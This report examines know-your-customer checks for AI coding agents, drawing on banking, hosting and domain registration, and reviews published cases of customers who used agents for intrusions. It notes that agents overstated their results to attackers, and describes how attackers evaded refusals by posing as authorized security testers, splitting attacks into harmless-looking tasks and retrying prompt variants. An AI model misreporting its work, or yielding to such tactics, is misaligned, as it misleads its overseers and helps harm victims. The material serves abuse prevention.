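# Customer Due Diligence for AI Coding Agent Services: Lessons from Cloud Hosting, Payments and Domain Names

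## Customer due diligence and coding agents

Customer due diligence is the work a business does to find out who a customer is, what they want the service for, and whether their later conduct fits that purpose. Know your customer (KYC) is the identity-checking part, though people often use the term for the whole process. Banks have done this work for decades under laws meant to stop money laundering. Cloud hosts, payment processors and domain registrars do versions of it too, because criminals need servers, card payments and web addresses.

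Companies that sell AI coding agents have come late to customer due diligence. A coding agent service is a hosted AI model that writes and runs code and uses other software tools over many steps for a customer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Earlier models completed a few lines in a code editor, but by February 2026 models could work alone for hours or even days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anyone who opens an account can use these agents, and some customers have used them to break into networks. A malicious customer is an account holder, or someone using another person's account, whose purpose is a crime or a serious breach of the provider's terms.

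### Four ways to reach an agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The customer's software sends the model a request and some code. The model replies with a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which chooses the next command. When that computer is the customer's own, as it often is, the provider's servers handle the commands and the returned output, but the provider cannot see the machine itself or anything else running on it. Providers also sell sessions on their own machines, where they can see more. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, all outbound network traffic in Claude Code web sessions passes through a proxy that logs it for abuse prevention.

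What else the provider knows depends on how the customer bought access. The simplest route is a subscription that a person takes out directly with the provider. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the company keeps prompts and outputs on its consumer plans. Anthropic can therefore review what a subscriber's agent has done.

Developers more often connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by volume. The account holder may be a company with thousands of users of its own. The provider can see the company and its traffic, but can't tell which user is behind a given request unless the company labels it. OpenAI asks its API customers to attach a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each end user. Companies have an incentive to comply because, under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious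 activity can lead OpenAI to temporarily suspend the whole organization's access if it sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may block only the user concerned.

Business customers can also ask for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs. Automated filters can still check each request, but the provider has little to review afterwards. The arrangement has exceptions. Anthropic may hold flagged material for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, and since June 2026 it has generally required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. It is now offering large customers the option of keeping the retained data in storage they control.

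Other companies buy models through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock customers hold an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, and AWS handles their data. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models. AWS does not share any of it with the company that made the model. If something looks wrong, AWS emails the customer with questions and may suspend a customer who doesn't answer. The model's maker may therefore not know who the customer is or what they are using the model for. This depends on the contract terms, which have changed. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* still made sharing prompts and outputs with Anthropic a condition of using Fable 5. By contrast, Anthropic handles the data on Microsoft Foundry and on the AWS and Google Cloud offerings that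 Anthropic runs itself.

The longest chains run through resellers. Some supply a model to other companies, and some run gateways that route requests to several model makers. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes how such a platform can register each company or end user it serves and tag requests with that record. The record can include a country, the date the account opened, and scrambled versions of a name and email address. The platform supplies these details, and Anthropic's *List User Profiles* states that the company does not verify them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar marker for a gateway's customers, which distinguishes end users without revealing who they are. These measures depend on the reseller's cooperation, and someone reselling access without permission has reason to omit or invent the details.

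### What banks do

In the United States the duty comes from a rule of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four requirements. A bank must:

- identify its customers and verify who they are;
- do the same for the people behind a company that opens an account, meaning anyone who owns 25 percent or more and one individual who controls it;
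- understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, in order to build a risk profile of the customer;
- keep monitoring the account, report suspicious transactions, and update what it knows as the risk requires.

The requirement about purpose also gives the bank a baseline for monitoring. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, has the bank work out which transactions a customer of this type would normally make. If a florist who expected to deposit a few thousand dollars a week starts receiving wires from six countries, the bank can compare the wires with that baseline and see that they are unusual.

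Banks do more due diligence on riskier customers. For a low-risk customer, a bank may be able to infer all it needs from the type of account. For a higher-risk customer, it carries out enhanced due diligence, which means asking about the source of the money, collecting financial statements and the names of major customers and suppliers, and reviewing the customer more often. The international standard, set by an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force, also takes this approach. The text in *Recommendation 10*, published by the task force's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires every element of due diligence, but the extent of each depends on risk.

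Bank reporting rules had little effect until regulators enforced them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money across accounts and days, which regulators call structuring. The rules have also become expensive to follow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

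They told this history to support an early proposal for applying KYC to AI. The US government would require cloud companies to check anyone renting enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cloud company would verify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a government high-risk profile. Because it already bills by the chip-hour, it could do this without reading anyone's data.

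But the proposal concerned the training of new models. Egan and Heim excluded the use of finished models, and they accepted that less advanced models below the threshold could still enable targeted cyberattacks. A threshold of this sort doesn't help with coding agents, because a customer who breaks into a network with a rented agent trains no model and may use no more computing than an ordinary programmer does. Their warning about structuring does apply to coding agents. They expected customers to split large projects into pieces below the threshold, and wanted cloud companies to detect a single entity posing as several customers.

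### Hosts, processors and registrars

Customer due diligence is most developed in banking, but cloud hosting, payments and domain names are more like coding agents. Each is an online service, open to strangers, that criminals need as a tool.

Cloud hosts have the fewest duties when a customer signs up. Egan and Heim found that in 2023 US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before selling access to advanced AI computing. Under US copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for what customers store on its servers as long as it acts once it knows about unlawful material. Hosts therefore usually act after an outside complaint. The host may then shut down the customer's server or close the whole account under its own terms, and a host that ignores complaints may lose its protection from liability.

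In card payments, the duty to vet customers falls first on the acquirer, the bank that connects a merchant to networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks' contracts require acquirers to vet merchants, and payment processors do much of that vetting for them. If the share of a merchant's payments that cardholders dispute or report as fraud exceeds a limit, the network charges the acquirer, which typically passes the cost to the processor and the merchant. A merchant dropped for cause may also be put on a shared list that other acquirers check before signing a merchant.

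The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the nonprofit that accredits domain registrars to sell names under endings such as .com. Since April 2024, its contract has required a registrar to act when it has actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware, botnets or pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a false site), or for spam that delivers any of these. The registrar typically suspends the domain. If it does nothing, ICANN can issue a breach notice and eventually withdraw the registrar's accreditation. But the duty applies to the domain rather than to the customer who registered it, who may own hundreds of others.

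### The same request from two customers

Coding agents have a defense that cloud hosts, payment companies and domain registrars lack: the model can refuse a request. Providers train models to turn down plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords, but the intent behind a request is rarely that clear. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone patching a program or from someone preparing to attack it. The model usually cannot check whether the code belongs to the user.

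Suppose a customer asks an agent to scan a hospital's login page for known flaws and write code that proves one of them works. A tester hired by the hospital may lawfully do this, but an extortionist who makes the same request commits a crime when the code runs, because the offense in the United States is access without authorization, whatever the technique. Requests like this, which can serve both defenders and attackers, are called dual-use requests. OpenAI likewise defines cyber abuse by malicious intent and lack of authorization. AWS, writing about content filters in general, acknowledges that they cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need.

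A model that refuses both the hospital and the extortionist fails a legitimate customer. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude Code blocking a security researcher's question about new configuration options in Git, a standard tool for managing code. Refusal may also delay the extortionist by only a few minutes. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. More patient attackers divide the work so that no single piece looks wrong. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so Anthropic argues for keeping data long enough to compare them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data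 logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI has made much the same point. Both companies were defending unpopular monitoring at the time, but structuring, in which people split up payments to avoid reporting rules, gives some independent reason to believe them.

So the provider has to judge the customer as well as the request, and it has three kinds of evidence. An identity signal is evidence of who the customer is, such as a passport, a company registration or a payment card. Anthropic may ask for a physical government ID and a live selfie. In the hospital case, this could show that a real security firm is behind the account, but not what the firm's employee will do next, or even that the employee is the one typing. Anthropic reports misuse through credentials stolen from its enterprise customers, whose own identity documents are presumably valid. Helton passed Anthropic's review for security researchers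 within days and then got Claude Code to write ransomware, which the approval explicitly excluded.

Behavioral signals come from how someone opens and operates an account, including the device, network, payments and timing. For example, suppose a two-hour-old account was paid for with a prepaid card and is being used on a laptop that the provider last saw on three accounts it closed. That account warrants review before the agent has done anything.

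A usage-pattern signal comes from what the customer asks the agent to do, and what the agent does, across sessions. The hired tester's agent might spend two weeks on one hospital's systems and finish with a report. The extortionist's might try forty unrelated organizations and copy patient files from the one it breaks into. This is the most direct evidence of the crime, but also the hardest to collect without reading honest customers' work. FFIEC cautions bank examiners that no single indicator necessarily determines a customer's risk, and the same seems true for coding agents.

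### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Coding agent services most resemble cloud hosts and domain registrars at sign-up. Customers of all three register remotely from almost anywhere, so providers can't use a check that FFIEC still suggests to banks, which is to consider how near a higher-risk customer lives to the branch. Accounts are also easy to replace, so closing one achieves little if the same person can open another. OpenAI warns its API customers that its blocks on individual users work only if those users cannot register again.

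The lessons from resale also apply well to coding agents. Hosts, processors and registrars all sell through intermediaries and have had to decide how responsible an intermediary should be for the customers it brings in. OpenAI's threat to suspend an entire organization over one unidentified user follows the same logic as a card network charging the acquirer for a merchant's fraud. Anthropic's business terms likewise require customers to make reasonable efforts to keep their own users within its usage policy.

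The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence of a customer's purpose. A payment processor sees an amount, a card and a merchant, and a registrar sees a name and a registration record. Cloud hosts often promise privacy, and Egan and Heim note that some sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for the host to look at a customer's data. A coding agent cannot work that way at present, because the model has to process a request to answer it. Whoever runs the model therefore has access, at least for a moment, to far better evidence of purpose than any of the older industries had. Whether anyone keeps that evidence, and whether it is the model's maker or a cloud company, depends on how the customer reaches the model and on the contract.

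Customer due diligence for coding agents is weakest in its legal basis. A bank's compliance department is backed by statutes, examiners, penalties, an international standard and, by Egan and Heim's count, 166 national financial intelligence units that exchange information. Registrars have a contractual list of what counts as abuse, and card networks use a ratio. Providers of coding agents have no comparable body of law and no shared definition of abuse. Each writes its own usage policy, so two providers can reach opposite decisions about the same penetration tester without either breaking a rule. Helton suspects that fear of liability may explain some of the existing checks, and expects the first lawsuit to show whether they were worth having.

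Coding agent providers also lack the complaints that prompt action in the older systems. A cardholder can dispute a false charge, which identifies the merchant, and someone who receives a phishing email can report the domain in the link. A hospital that has lost its files in an intrusion usually cannot make a similar complaint, because little in the intrusion ties it to a particular model, let alone to an account.

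## What malicious customers have done with coding agents

Almost everything publicly known about malicious customers of coding agents comes from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of customers they have removed. Most of the cases here involve Anthropic's model, Claude, but that may only be because Anthropic has published the most detail about agents breaking into networks.

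Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. About 560 of them (67.3 percent) used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of that data, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In the best-documented cases, the customer also had the agent carry out the attack.

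### Attackers who claimed to be security testers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The criminal kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout the work. In that file, the criminal claimed to be an authorized security tester working under official support contracts.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, got into networks, collected passwords and copied files. It then analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files rather than locking them as ransomware gangs do. Demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000 in Bitcoin. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers,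 emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began building a classifier, an automated filter trained to recognize this sort of attack. It did not report what type of account the criminal had bought.

The second case is a larger spying operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They had built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave these to several copies of Claude Code.

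People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. The agent did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The agent, Claude, held the group back somewhat by mistakenly reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

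Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", but does not say when the attack began. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities, so the operators may have kept some access for part of that time.

Both attackers falsely claimed to be security testers, and nobody seems to have checked. If a provider had asked which firm employed the tester and which client had hired the firm, the extortionist would at least have had to forge some documents, though a state agency could probably produce convincing ones.

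### Attackers on other people's accounts

By 2026 some attackers no longer relied on their own accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several who used stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whose account to charge, and anyone who has the code looks like that customer to the provider.

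Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, found such keys inside networks they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another affiliate breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and contacted victims and authorities.

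At that speed, a provider that notices an attack within a day is too late to protect the first victim. It can still protect later ones, which matters a good deal when the same operator is attacking dozens in turn.

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The campaign targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. At least 14 of the 42 organizations on the attacker's list suffered an internal breach. The stolen data included party donor and member records, student applications, some of them from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The attacker also had Claude build a search engine that combined this material with older leaks, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

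The hacktivist rotated among the keys, and the attack traffic was mixed with the real customers' traffic. A passport check at sign-up would have made no difference. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the campaign but does not say how it first noticed the attack.

### Students, a consultant and free accounts

Other malicious customers might have passed an identity check under their own names. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group in Changsha, China, and identified two of its operators as undergraduates studying computing. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations. It took student data in bulk from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

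The students' group also had agents searching continuously for unknown flaws in security products. One of these automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Much of this work was dual-use. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

A single Claude subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. Users could enter a phone number and receive an intelligence file on its owner, and the consultant had the platform's warrant requirement removed from that function. The case involved no break-in, but it seriously breached Anthropic's ban on surveillance without consent, whatever its status under Malian law. Anthropic closed the account, but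 the platform kept working because it ran on the agency's own machines with a locally installed model.

An Iranian developer used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organizations to build malware and fake login pages targeting people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less reliable when the developer split the work into ordinary-looking web development jobs over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic found that the developer used Claude to build and test tools, not to run live attacks, so the case is less dramatic than the others but probably closer to what most of the 832 banned accounts were doing.

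### How providers noticed

The published cases describe the attacks at length but cover detection in a phrase or two, if at all. The table groups the cases by the signal that seems to have exposed each one. It includes several smaller cases because the provider disclosed more about how it detected the activity.

| Signal | Case | Provider | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Phishing group that registered with an email address reportedly also used for phishing | OpenAI | Not stated |
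| Behavioral | North Korean malware group using known internet addresses and domains | Anthropic | Almost none for two of four accounts |
| Behavioral | Accounts using infrastructure related to two Chinese groups | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Usage-pattern | Chinese state espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Usage-pattern | Russian-speaking malware developer | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Probably usage-pattern | Data extortionist, 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated; up to 17 or more victims in a month |
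| Outside tip | North Korean remote workers | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Not disclosed | ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | Not stated; one stolen key worked for about three weeks |
| Not disclosed | French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | Not stated; campaign ran for a month |
| Not disclosed | Changsha group, Malian consultant, Iranian malware developer | Anthropic | Not stated |

The quickest detection came from a behavioral signal. On October 22, 2024, a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts but missed the other two. Anthropic was a little lucky that the group abandoned those without entering a prompt.

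OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) reports a similar link between banned ChatGPT accounts and two known Chinese hacking groups. This kind of matching depends on others having already studied the attacker and on the attacker reusing equipment, so it would not have helped with a first-time criminal.

Usage patterns exposed both the Chinese espionage operation and a Russian-speaking malware developer. Anthropic found the developer with Clio, its tool for analyzing conversations in bulk while protecting privacy, but possibly not in time. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

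The extortionist is harder to classify. In the same report, Anthropic describes a nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Its investigators found that campaign, like the report's first case, through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts look for attackers without waiting for an alert. The first case is presumably the extortionist. If so, no standing detector caught either customer, and Anthropic built the detectors afterwards.

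Outside information mattered most when the customer's work looked innocent. North Koreans who had obtained remote programming jobs under false identities used Claude to do those jobs. About 61 percent of their activity was front-end web development, much like any junior developer's work. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more by exchanging intelligence privately. In *Cyber Operation*, another 2025 case study, OpenAI linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the accounts' operators had posted evidence of their activities in the groups' Telegram channel.

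Evidence of identity appears only once in the table, as an email address. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, does not establish whether the address exposed the account or merely confirmed a suspicion. None of the providers credits a passport or a company registration with catching anyone in these cases. Identity checks may still work, because the cases cover only customers who got an account, took over somebody else's, or at least reached the sign-up page. A criminal who saw a request for identification and left would not appear in a case report.

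### The rise in fall 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found that attackers were moving from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use. Google also identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

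On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

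How much of this ran on hosted models is unclear. The British agency described attackers combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware has no provider to check them. Resold access passes through a provider's accounts, but under someone else's name. If most of the rise came from open models, even excellent customer checks at Anthropic and OpenAI would have prevented little of it directly.

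The provider reports can't settle this, because each company mainly sees attackers who used its own product, but they include some examples of switching. Anthropic describes operators who ran local models alongside Claude, and notes that anyone can now download attack frameworks that automate much of what the 2025 espionage group had to build.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports count only detected abuse. The figure of 832 banned accounts comes without the number of malicious customers Anthropic missed or the number of legitimate ones it banned by mistake, so it can't provide a base rate or a false positive rate. Two-thirds of these accounts made offensive tools, but the share among all malicious customers may be lower, because automated filters probably recognize malware more easily than, say, a false claim of employment.

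The provider also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover romance and other scams, online targeting and covert influence campaigns, but no network intrusions. OpenAI may have seen few intrusions in that period or may have chosen to publish other cases.

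Publication serves the companies' interests too. Anthropic uses its 2026 biology cases to argue that safe access to powerful models requires evidence about accounts and institutions, as well as data retention, which Anthropic had already begun to impose. The cases may well support the argument, but Anthropic selected them and holds nearly all the underlying evidence.

Even in published cases, the provider sees only part of the attack. Anthropic could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cautions that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that attackers may use different models for different stages. A provider can therefore overestimate what its agent contributed, or miss victims whom the attacker reached by other means. Some accounts of the damage also rely on the attackers' own claims. The ShinyHunters affiliates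 claimed that they could remotely control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Claude often overstated its results to the espionage group, so a log in which an agent reports a successful break-in is weak evidence by itself.

Outsiders can rarely check who was responsible. Anthropic's 2025 espionage report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as attackers' internet addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. Its September 2026 report lists such traces for several cases, including one in which a suspected Russian intelligence group used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Anthropic found that its evidence fitted public reporting on a known Russian group, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

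That much corroboration is unusual. OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for part of a campaign to copy its models, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

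## Checking who the customer is

Both the data extortionist and the Chinese espionage group told Claude they were security testers. A provider that wanted to check the claim would probably have started by asking for identification. But an identity check only establishes whether the person opening an account is the person named on an official document. Confirming that person's job takes separate evidence from an employer or a client.

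Online services usually send the customer to a specialist company, which runs a series of tests and returns a result. Anthropic, for example, uses Persona Identities. The sequence below is typical, though services often leave out steps or change the order.

### From passport to selfie

The customer first photographs a passport, driver's license or identity card. Software checks that the picture is sharp and reads the name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. The two lines of type at the bottom of a passport's photo page include check digits, which the issuer calculates from the other characters, so the software can usually tell if it has misread a character. A forger can calculate check digits too, so a document that passes these checks has plausible text but could still be fake.

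Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the customer to have the physical identity document in hand. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and photos of photos, which can hide signs of tampering. It also rejects digital driver's licenses, which is a little odd, since a license with a digital signature can be harder to forge than a plastic card.

Software next checks whether the document is authentic by comparing its layout, typeface and security features with a reference copy of that type of document and looking for signs of editing. Some systems also ask the customer to tilt the document so that a hologram moves. Most modern passports also contain a chip holding data signed by the government that issued them. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature, which is much stronger evidence than a photograph because a forger doesn't have the government's secret key.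 Anthropic's instructions don't mention reading the chip. Even a perfect authenticity test can't show that the person holding the passport is its owner, because a stolen passport would also pass.

The live selfie and the face match are meant to catch people using stolen documents. The customer films their face, sometimes turning their head on request, and software looks for signs of a printed photo, a screen or a mask. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a prepared video, such as a deepfake, directly into the verification software. Anthropic appears to have previously let customers use a webcam, but it now asks them to use a phone. It gives no reason, but it may be because software that imitates a webcam is easy to install on a laptop.

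To compare the faces, the software turns the selfie and the document photo into lists of numbers and calculates a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software counts the faces as a match. A match is decent evidence that the customer is the document's owner, though someone who looks a lot like the owner could also pass.

The provider may also search earlier customers for the same face or document number. This can help it catch a banned customer who returns with a new email address but the same passport. But face searches produce more false matches as the number of customers grows. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, about one honest new customer in ten will match somebody in a search of 100,000 earlier customers. In a search of 10 million, each new customer will match ten people on average. The provider then needs a much stricter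 threshold for a match, or it can search only the faces of customers it has banned.

Sanctions screening compares the customer's name and date of birth with government lists of people the company may not do business with. Common names and inconsistent spellings produce many false alarms. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that the customer isn't sanctioned, since a sanctioned hacker using somebody else's passport won't match the lists.

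A customer who passes every step probably presented their own identity document, but the provider still doesn't know who will use the account afterward or what they will use it for.

Identity checks can still be useful against malicious users. A criminal who has handed over a real passport is easier to prosecute, and a provider that searches for duplicates is less likely to readmit them by accident. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a short note from the research firm Forrester, predicts that the checks will deter some hackers and help Anthropic connect a user's activity. It also expects some users to switch to services that don't check identity or to run models on their own machines, which attackers can also do.

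### How often the checks fail

Every step can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting an honest customer. For the face match, testers measure these errors with the false match rate (the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts) and the false non-match rate (the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects). Raising the match threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor that quotes only one of these rates, because the vendor can improve either one by worsening the other.

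Tests of document and selfie checks measure two error rates, one for attacks accepted and one for genuine attempts rejected. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing selfie checks, testers report the rate of accepted attacks separately for each type of attack. Otherwise, a system that stops every printed photo but accepts half of all silicone masks would look respectable on average, even though criminals could use masks to get past it.

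The share of failed checks that involve impostors depends on how many impostors apply, as well as on the check's error rates. Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 100 impostors go through a check that wrongly rejects 3 percent of genuine customers and wrongly accepts 5 percent of impostors. The check stops 95 impostors but also rejects 3,000 genuine customers, so a provider that treated every failed check as fraud would be wrong about 97 percent of the time.

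Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check, and finds that retaking the photo in better light or using another document resolves most failures. But retries also give an impostor more chances. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 14 percent.

Testers can measure these rates in a laboratory by recruiting volunteers, producing forged documents and masks, and counting the results. The measured rate of accepted attacks depends on which attacks the testers thought of, and a new deepfake tool can make a good result obsolete. In a live service, appeals reveal some of the honest customers whom the system rejected, but successful impostors have no reason to come forward. Anthropic's help page on verification gives neither error rate.

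These figures also measure only errors about who customers are, not what they intend to do, so a check with no errors would still admit every criminal willing to use their own name.

### When the customer is a company

A business check starts with a legal name, an address and a registration number, which the provider looks up in an official company register. A match shows that a company with those details exists. In many countries, though, anyone can form a company online in about a day for a small fee, and the register may record whatever the founder files without checking it.

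The provider also needs to know whether the applicant acts for the company. An extortionist can copy a respected security firm's registration number from the firm's own website. To check, the provider can contact the firm through an address or telephone number that the provider has found independently. This is a better test than an identity document, which shows who the applicant is but not where they work.

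Finally, the provider can ask who owns and controls the company. US banks must identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a business customer. This rule alone would miss five partners with 20 percent each, which is one reason banks must also identify a person who controls the business. Tracing owners through several layers of companies in different countries is slow, and the trail may end in a country that keeps its ownership records secret.

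Anthropic asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number, plus an individual's photo ID and possibly a selfie. Its list of what to have ready does not include information about who owns the organization. In the hospital example, a provider would also have to ask for the contract or call the hospital to find out whether the hospital had hired the security firm.

### Evidence from domain names

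The best evidence on whether identity checks reduce abuse comes from domain registration. Phishers constantly need new domain names, and they buy a disproportionate share from a few registrars. ICANN, which accredits registrars, paid for a study to find out why.

For *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues collected phishing addresses from three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They kept only domains that criminals had probably registered themselves, excluding legitimate websites that criminals had hacked. For 14,474 of these domains, spread over 31 registrars, they had data on what the registrar offered at the time. They gathered 73 features of registrars and domain endings, including prices, payment methods and identity requirements. To see what registrars checked, they tried to open accounts with faulty details, such as an email address without the @ sign. Of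 the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six verified that a phone number worked.

The study's main statistical model estimates the number of malicious domains for each of 1,066 pairings of a registrar and a domain ending, such as NameSilo and .top. The table shows the associations most relevant to customer checks, adjusted for the model's other features.

| Feature | Difference in the number of malicious domains |
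|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may register | 63 percent fewer |
| Email or phone confirmed before purchase | 70 percent fewer |
| Payment by bank transfer accepted | 74 percent fewer |
| Payment in cryptocurrency accepted | 30 percent more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49 percent more |
| Registration or account creation through an API | 401 percent more |

The 63 percent reduction is associated with 14 restrictions that the INFERMAL study combined into one variable. They include a required ID, a local address, membership of a profession and limits on a site's content. The study did not test identity documents separately, so the figure does not show the effect of checking passports alone. *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (ICANN, 2025) nevertheless credits the reduction to registrars that use identity verification, registration delays or business checks. ICANN is more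 careful elsewhere in the document, explaining that the study's percentages are correlations and do not establish that any feature causes abuse by itself.

Another weakness of the main model is that none of its 14 variables measures how many domains a registrar sells, so a small registrar or a rarely used domain ending will tend to have few malicious domains whatever customer checks apply. The other model partly avoids this problem by comparing the malicious domains with about 15,400 ordinary ones, sampled to reflect each registrar's market share. In this model, restrictions are associated with 19 percent lower odds that a domain is malicious, and confirming an email address or phone number makes no detectable difference.

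The study also found that registrars offering free SSL certificates, which give a website the padlock symbol in a browser, had 81 percent fewer malicious domains. Most phishing sites use such certificates, so offering them free seems unlikely to deter phishers. The result probably reflects some other difference between registrars, and the same could be true of the result for identity requirements.

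The Danish registry offers a more direct test, because suspected scam shops were counted before and after it tightened its checks. In November 2017, an analysis for DIFO, the association responsible for Denmark's .dk ending, found 3,075 active web shops that were probably scams, or 6.73 percent of all .dk web shops. The registry then introduced stricter identity checks. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03 percent, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. After the registry tightened its checks on foreign customers again, only about 50 were left, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

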